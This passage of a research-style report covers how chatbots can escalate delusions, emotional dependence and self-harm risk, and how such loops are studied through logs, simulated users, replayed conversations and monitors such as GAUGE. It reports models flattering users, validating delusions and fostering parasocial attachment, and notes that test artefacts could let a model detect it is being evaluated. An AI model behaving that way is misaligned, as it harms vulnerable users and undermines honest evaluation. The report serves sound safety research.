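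A later update deals with risks that build up gradually. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short, temporary notes that carry signs of serious danger from one chat to another. ChatGPT can then treat an ambiguous request more cautiously if the user described wanting to hurt someone the day before. In tests of long single conversations, the update improved safe responses by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the 50 per cent improvement could be a rise from 20 to 30 per cent or from 60 to 90.

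The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so they sometimes contain mistakes. An error could make ChatGPT respond cautiously to someone who poses no danger, which is one reason to keep the summaries brief and temporary. They cover suicide, self-harm and violence, but not false beliefs without such a threat, so the teacher's theory about the blackbirds would probably not trigger a summary.

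OpenAI is also trying to involve people outside the chat. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT could notify if the user seemed to need support. Parents who link their accounts to their teenagers' already receive safety notifications. A notification can bring help the user has refused to seek, but users who fear one may stop telling the chatbot the truth.

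### What California requires

California's first companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this to include some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express such thoughts to crisis services. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break (LegiScan, *Bill Text*). Individuals can sue for damages of at least $1,000, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

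On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stricter law for children, SB 1119. It is named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). An analysis by the California State Assembly notes that a coalition of trade associations opposed the bill unless it was amended, objecting that its rules were burdensome and overly prescriptive.

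The law (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) limits under-18s by default to one hour per session and two hours per day. Push notifications and memory of past conversations must be off by default, and only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from flattering children excessively, claiming to be sentient, simulating romantic interest or discouraging breaks. If there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, the operator must notify a parent with a linked account or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

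These rules address several causes of escalation, but the time limits affect only the number of exchanges. A chatbot that strengthens a false belief can still do so for an hour. Users aged 16 or 17 may also be able to reopen a stored conversation the next day, because the law counts this as persistent memory only if the operator uses the conversation to build a lasting profile.

The law also doesn't specify what a chatbot should do after a child refuses a referral. It does require reasonable measures to keep chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support, which could discourage replies like Claude Opus 5's promise to stay with the user. The general rules on crisis referral also cover adults, but the time limits apply only to children unless an operator chooses to extend the children's protections to everyone instead of checking ages.

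As of December 2026, SB 243's three-hour reminder for minors is still in force. The new law removes that requirement when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its session limits and most of its other protections do not begin until 1 July. Under the law's wording, California therefore appears to require neither the reminders nor the session limits for those six months.

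## How the loops are studied: logs, experiments, simulated users and monitors

Most tests of de-escalation record what the chatbot writes but not whether the user calms down. Studies that follow both sides take longer and need consent from people who may be unwell, and researchers can't deliberately produce the most harmful conversations in them. They therefore use several designs, each covering a different part of the loop.

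| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Donated logs | What people and chatbots wrote in severe cases, and in what order | How common such cases are, and what other replies would have led to |
| Analysis by providers | How common a pattern is on one product | What happens to users outside the chat |
| Randomised experiments | Whether a change to the chatbot changes people | Rare or severe harm |
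| Simulated users | How a model responds to pressure that researchers control | Whether real people would behave that way |
| Replayed logs | How another model would reply at the same point in a real conversation | What the user would have written next |
| Live monitors | Which conversations show warning signs as they happen | Whether the user is in danger, and whether stepping in would help |

Donated logs and provider data both come from real use. The donated logs that Moore and colleagues labelled show severe spirals message by message, which let Mehta and colleagues model their sequence, but all the donors had reported harm. A provider can search millions of conversations, including uneventful ones, to estimate how rare spirals are, but it decides what to count, and outsiders can seldom check the result.

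Neither source separates the chatbot's effect from the traits of people who use it heavily. Random assignment can do this, but only for the variables researchers assign. In the 28-day trial of ChatGPT, they assigned the type of chat but not the amount of use.

### A simulated-user test, step by step

With a simulated user, researchers can put a chatbot under severe pressure thousands of times without endangering anyone. Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026), in *CoMPASS*, used this design to test whether chatbots encourage parasocial attachment, a one-sided bond with something that can't return it. A test of this kind has five steps:

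1. The researchers write a persona. One of the four in CoMPASS is Ray, a 58-year-old retired engineer and recent widower, who opens with small talk.
2. They write an escalation script. For attachment, it tells the simulated user to show unusual appreciation at first, then describe a genuine connection, and finally treat the chatbot as one of the most important relationships in his life. Other scripts have the user treat the chatbot as a person, depend on it for decisions and company, or do all three. In a control condition, the user does none of this.
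3. A language model plays the persona and talks to the model under test. In CoMPASS, Claude Sonnet 4 played the user for up to 12 exchanges.
4. Another model scores each reply. CoMPASS has seven scores, each from 0 for keeping a boundary to 3 for actively reinforcing the attachment.
5. People score a sample of the same replies to check the judge. Singh and colleagues have not done this yet. They compared two judge models instead, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

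The full test had 800 conversations, with five repeats of every combination of eight models, four personas and five conditions. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's scores. The last column shows how the attachment score changed when the user escalated in all three ways at once.

| Model tested | Average score, all conditions | Change in attachment score per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | −0.02 |
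| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | +0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | +0.31 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.82 | +0.32 |
| An older Grok Fast | 0.99 | +0.23 |

Models from the same company scored similarly regardless of size, which suggests that training choices matter more than scale. All eight models were free to consumers in April 2026, and their makers have since released newer models.

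The order of the models is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. The two judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, ranked the models almost identically, but GPT-5.2 gave a score of 0 to only 8.9 per cent of replies, compared with Claude Sonnet 4's 52.4 per cent. With GPT-5.2 as judge, the highest average was 2.4 times the lowest, compared with 7.1 times with Claude Sonnet 4, and the combined pressure reliably raised the scores of four models instead of six. In 7 of 24 comparisons between one type of pressure and the control, the judges disagreed about whether the pressure raised or lowered the score.

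The ranking held with an OpenAI judge, so favouritism in scoring probably doesn't explain the Claude models' low scores. But Singh and colleagues have not repeated the test with a different model playing the user, and Claude models may just be better at resisting a user played by another Claude model.

### The same model in two settings

Most automated tests use an API, which lets software send text directly to a model. Consumers use a finished product, which may add hidden instructions, filters and memory. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, tests whether this difference matters.

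Spiral-Bench, a 2025 test by Sam Paech, has 30 opening prompts on themes such as mania, conspiracies and AI consciousness. One model plays the user for 20 exchanges, and GPT-5 grades the tested model's replies for nine behaviours, including pushback, escalation and reinforcing delusions. Paech also worked on a later study that built on the test.

Kirgis and colleagues ran 14 of the prompts with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both through the API and in ChatGPT. This gave 56 conversations of 20 exchanges each. The model Kimi K2 played the user, and research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand. Two research assistants and GPT-5 then graded all 1,120 replies.

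GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, where it also referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 differed less between the two settings and behaved slightly worse in ChatGPT. Within ChatGPT, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. From these figures, the gap through the API works out to about six times or more, so an API test alone would have exaggerated how much ChatGPT had improved.

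The study does not identify which part of the product caused the difference. Memory of past chats was not the cause, because the researchers used ChatGPT's temporary chats, which don't use that memory.

Results also depended on the date of the test. In August 2025, GPT-5, tested through the API, showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed under the same model name. A published score may therefore describe a version that users no longer have.

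These ratios are imprecise because each setting had only 14 conversations. The two human graders agreed only moderately about individual behaviours (a correlation of 0.41), and each agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other grader.

### Why a scripted user can't calm down

A simulated user reflects its designer's theory of how people respond. CoMPASS gives its simulated user a deep need to escalate and rules out any change of heart. The model playing the user must revise any message that an observer would read as backing off. This is a fair way to test whether a chatbot keeps a boundary under pressure, but a reply that would have calmed a real widower can't calm the simulated one. The test also can't measure how much of the chatbot's tone a person takes on, which is one of the two parts of the loop's gain.

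Some simulated users can't end a conversation early. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) examines a widely used test of customer-service agents in which the user stops only after reaching its goal, so that "willingness is a fixed input, not a behavior". In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the simulated user finally agreed to call a crisis line, then kept chatting while it reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at a hospital.

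*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared simulated users with the people they imitated, using real ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Several models wrote the user's next message, and a judge model labelled whether each real and simulated message pushed back.

| Who wrote the next message | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement |
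|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |

The rows cover slightly different sets of conversations. GPT-6 Luna pushed back equally often whether the chatbot had agreed or disagreed, because it mainly objected to statements it considered wrong. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but GPT-6 Luna, playing that user, explained why it was mistaken. Claude Opus 5.5 responded to agreement and disagreement much as people did, but pushed back more than twice as often as they did.

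This habit could distort a test of delusional spirals. A chatbot's endorsements would look harmless if the simulated believer kept correcting his own belief, and more dangerous than they are if he were told to escalate. Showing GPT-6 Luna examples of real users' messages brought its overall rate of pushback closer to theirs, but did not make its responses to being challenged more like theirs.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on practical tasks. The simulators gave more positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models did not necessarily imitate people more faithfully.

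A simulated user can have a state that changes during the conversation. In Ye, Xiang and colleagues' *EmoHarbor* (2026), one model writes a private note after every reply about what the user now thinks, feels and wants. A second model uses that note to write the user's next message, so the user can calm down or say goodbye. A third model rates the conversation from the user's point of view.

The team also checked the ratings against 183 conversations that real people had held and scored. The judge's scores for improvement in mood correlated with the participants' own at 0.43 when it was given only the conversation, and at 0.61 when it was also given a profile of the user and a description of the user's inner state. The design is more realistic than a fixed script, but a language model still determines what would make the user feel better.

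### Replaying conversations and changing the history

DelusionEval replays real users' messages to new models, so it doesn't require simulated users. But because the messages are fixed, it can't show whether a user would calm down in response to a new model's replies. The method let Moore and colleagues compare many models at the same difficult moments and distinguish models that only avoided harm from those that helped.

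Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-9B had the lowest rate of sycophancy, at 9.9 per cent, and a low rate of delusional behaviours. But when a user expressed suicidal or violent thoughts, it discouraged harm in only 5.0 per cent of its replies, compared with 63.2 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 25.0 per cent for the original chatbots. A single safety score could rank Qwen3.5-9B highly even though it rarely intervened. Moore and colleagues suggest that their test may understate the problem in some products because it leaves out hidden instructions and memory.

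The reverse experiment changes the earlier history but keeps the model and the latest messages the same. In *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, Chen (2026) gave small open models one of two histories. The chatbot had presented itself as the user's only real support in one history and had kept boundaries in the other. Both conversations then continued with identical neutral messages.

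The models' attitudes stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point index even after Chen removed the instructions that had created those attitudes. Deleting the messages that had shifted a model restored its earlier attitude, but continuing the conversation with those messages in place did not. Chen calls this persistence "lock-in", and it reached full strength within about six exchanges.

This result need not conflict with the Assistant Axis experiments, in which ordinary questions brought a model back towards its assistant character, because the two studies measured different things. A model can sound like an assistant while still responding as if it were the user's only friend. Chen's result is a reason to start a new chat instead of waiting for an old one to recover, but Chen created most of the chat histories artificially and tested no real users.

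### Scoring the course of a conversation

A chatbot's last reply can be safe even if its earlier replies were harmful. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) argues that tests should report when warning signs first appear, how they build up, and whether the chatbot keeps trying to help. For example, in Kirgis and colleagues' test, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often in ChatGPT, but GPT-4o's suggestions peaked at the fourth exchange and then declined, while GPT-5's increased as the conversation went on.

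The simplest method is to score every exchange separately. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) rates each reply from 1, for challenging a delusion, to 3, for validating or amplifying it. It uses a second prompt to rate empathy, so a kind reply that endorses a delusion scores well for empathy but badly for its handling of the delusion.

Tan, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories*, score the user's side instead. Their framework, ETrajEval, divides mood into numbered states from low to high and estimates the user's state after each exchange. It then calculates three measures. The first, the baseline emotional level, is the average state after each of T exchanges:

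BEL = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) ÷ T

The second, emotional trajectory volatility, compares upward and downward moves:

ETV = sum over all pairs i < j of ω(i) × (e(j) − e(i)) × (m(i,j) − m(j,i))

Here m(i,j) is the probability that a user in state i moves to state j after one exchange, e(j) − e(i) is the distance between the states, and ω(i) gives more weight to improvements from a low state. Despite its name, a high ETV means that upward moves outweigh downward ones, not that the user's mood is unstable. The third measure, the emotional centroid position, pairs the average state before an exchange with the average state after it.

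Suppose there are three states, with 1 for low, 2 for neutral and 3 for good. Setting every weight ω to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple.

| | User who recovers | User who declines |
|---|---|---|
| States, beginning before the first exchange | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 |
| BEL | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| ETV | +1.50 | −1.33 |
| Average before and after an exchange | 1.75 and 2.25 | 2.75 and 2.25 |

The first user moves from state 1 to state 2 half the time, which contributes 0.5, and always moves from state 2 to state 3, which contributes 1. The averages are identical, but ETV shows that one user improved while the other got worse. The centroid adds less, because if the probabilities come from counting the moves in a single conversation, the gap between the centroid's two numbers depends only on the first and last states.

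To compare models, Tan, Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user in 118 situations for 40 exchanges. In some conversations the user received up to three pieces of bad news, which the chatbot had to infer from the user's messages. The models could usually bring the user back to a neutral mood, but repeated bad news slowed the recovery.

The program that classified the user's mood matched human labels about 90 per cent of the time in English and 75 per cent in Chinese.

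### Monitoring a reply while the model writes it

Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, propose a monitor called GAUGE that looks for emotional risk in the model's own probabilities. At each step of a reply, GAUGE reads off the logarithms of the model's probabilities for a fixed list of emotional words, including words the model never writes, and averages them over the T steps:

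z = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) ÷ T

Each r is a list of numbers, one per emotional word. To learn which patterns are risky, GAUGE processes conversations that people have labelled as harmful (S = +1) or safe (S = −1), and adjusts a list of weights λ after each one:

λ(new) = (1 − β) × λ(old) + α × S × ẑ

Here ẑ is z scaled to length 1, α sets the speed of learning, and β sets how fast old examples fade. The weights then stay fixed while GAUGE scores new replies in two ways:

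NRS = cos(λ, z)

ARP = sum of λ(i) × Z(i) ÷ sum of λ(i)

The negative risk shift (NRS) is the cosine similarity between the reply's pattern and the harmful pattern, so it is higher when the two point in similar directions. The absolute risk potential (ARP) detects replies with a high overall level of risk, using Z(i), which measures how unusual each word's value is.

Suppose the list contains only "hopeless" and "calm", with weights of 0.8 and −0.6. If their average log-probabilities during a reply are −4 and −8, "hopeless" is the more likely word and the NRS is 0.18. Swapping the two values gives an NRS of −0.45. The ARP formula has a weakness because it divides by the sum of the weights. That sum is only 0.2 here, and dividing by a number so close to zero can produce very large scores.

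Although its name refers to a shift, the NRS describes a single reply, not the change from the previous one. A developer would have to track it over several replies to see escalation, and it doesn't measure how the user reacted.

GAUGE adds only 2 to 3 per cent to the time a reply takes, but its scores are not accurate enough to act on alone. On a test set of labelled conversations, it scored a harmful conversation higher than a safe one about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 59 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model from Meta.

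On a second test, GAUGE missed 18 of 299 harmful requests aimed at children, while Llama Guard 3 missed 291. This result is hard to interpret without a false alarm rate on harmless requests, because a monitor that blocked every request would miss none.

### False alarms, privacy and consent

Severe spirals are rare, so even a good monitor would mostly flag harmless conversations. If 100 out of 100,000 conversations were dangerous, a monitor that caught 80 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the rest would raise 80 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. Adding a helpline number to all the flagged conversations would do little harm, but notifying 9,990 families by mistake would be intrusive.

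Sympathetic replies are especially likely to cause false alarms. Park and colleagues warn that GAUGE could give a high score to "I understand why you feel hopeless", because supportive and harmful replies can use the same words. GAUGE may also miss slang and emojis, which teenagers use heavily.

Better software may not solve this, because the text doesn't contain everything that matters. Chen found that people agreed well about replies that clearly encouraged or discouraged dependence, but hardly at all about those in between. Giving judge models the whole conversation did not help them agree. A reply such as "I'm here with you" may comfort someone who has close friends but deepen the isolation of someone who has none. Morrin makes a similar point from psychiatry, where the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

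Studying more of people's lives to fill this gap intrudes on privacy. A donated log may mention a partner's illness or a manager's name, although neither person agreed to take part. For DelusionEval, Moore and colleagues used software to replace names and other identifying details, and eight researchers then checked the excerpts by hand. They could not reliably remove identifying details from longer histories, so they released only short excerpts, under a data-use agreement. Outsiders therefore can't fully check the finding that long contexts make models behave worse.

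Removing names can also affect a test. Some replacements in DelusionEval were full names with professional titles, which look odd in a casual chat and could allow a model to detect that it is being tested.

Consent is harder when someone is unwell. A person in the middle of a delusion may hand over a log to prove a discovery and regret it after recovering, so researchers need to ask again later and allow withdrawal. Morrin proposes that patients with suspected chatbot-related episodes donate transcripts and agree to have them linked to their health records. Identifying details would stay separate, and researchers would work only in secure systems with strict limits on access. The health records would add outcomes that chat logs lack, such as hospital admissions and changes in medication.

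### A safe test of cause and effect

Researchers can weaken the loop for some people and see whether they do better, since it would be unethical to lead people into a delusion to test whether a chatbot can cause one. Morrin recommends supervised experiments that compare chatbot settings and measure participants' certainty, willingness to consider opposing evidence, agitation, sleep and desire to continue chatting.

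A feasible study could recruit adults who have a minor worry of their own, such as an unexplained message from a manager. It would exclude people with a history of psychosis or mania, or with current suicidal thoughts. All participants would talk to the same carefully tested chatbot for ten exchanges.

For a random half, a second model would rewrite each message in neutral language before the chatbot read it. "Oh God, she was short with me on Thursday too" would become "My manager was also curt on Thursday." The chatbot would receive the same facts, but the user's tone could no longer shape its reply. A separate random draw would decide whether the software also rewrote the chatbot's own earlier replies in its context, to test whether their tone keeps an alarming conversation going.

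Participants would rate their alarm and certainty after every exchange, and report the next day how they had slept and whether they had spoken to anyone about the worry. If alarm fell faster when the chatbot received neutral messages, its response to the user's tone must have been helping to sustain the alarm. If alarm fell more slowly, that response must have been calming. Either result would be evidence about the feedback itself, unlike a comparison between a warm and a cold chatbot.

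The neutral version could seem cold and upset some people, so the researchers would need to explain the rewriting beforehand, end any conversation in which alarm passed a set limit, and have a clinician available.

An experiment with about 800 participants would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations from either change. Testing whether the two changes strengthen each other would take about four times as many participants for an effect of the same size.

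That experiment would cover everyday worry but not rarer harms such as delusions. To study those, a provider could randomise the order in which users receive a promising safety update. Users still waiting would be the comparison group, and nobody would get a worse chatbot than the current one.

If 1 user in 10,000 had a crisis each month and the update prevented a fifth of those crises, an experiment would need about 3.5 million users in each group to detect the difference within a month. Only the largest providers have that many users, and they would need a way to count crises that doesn't rely on chat logs.
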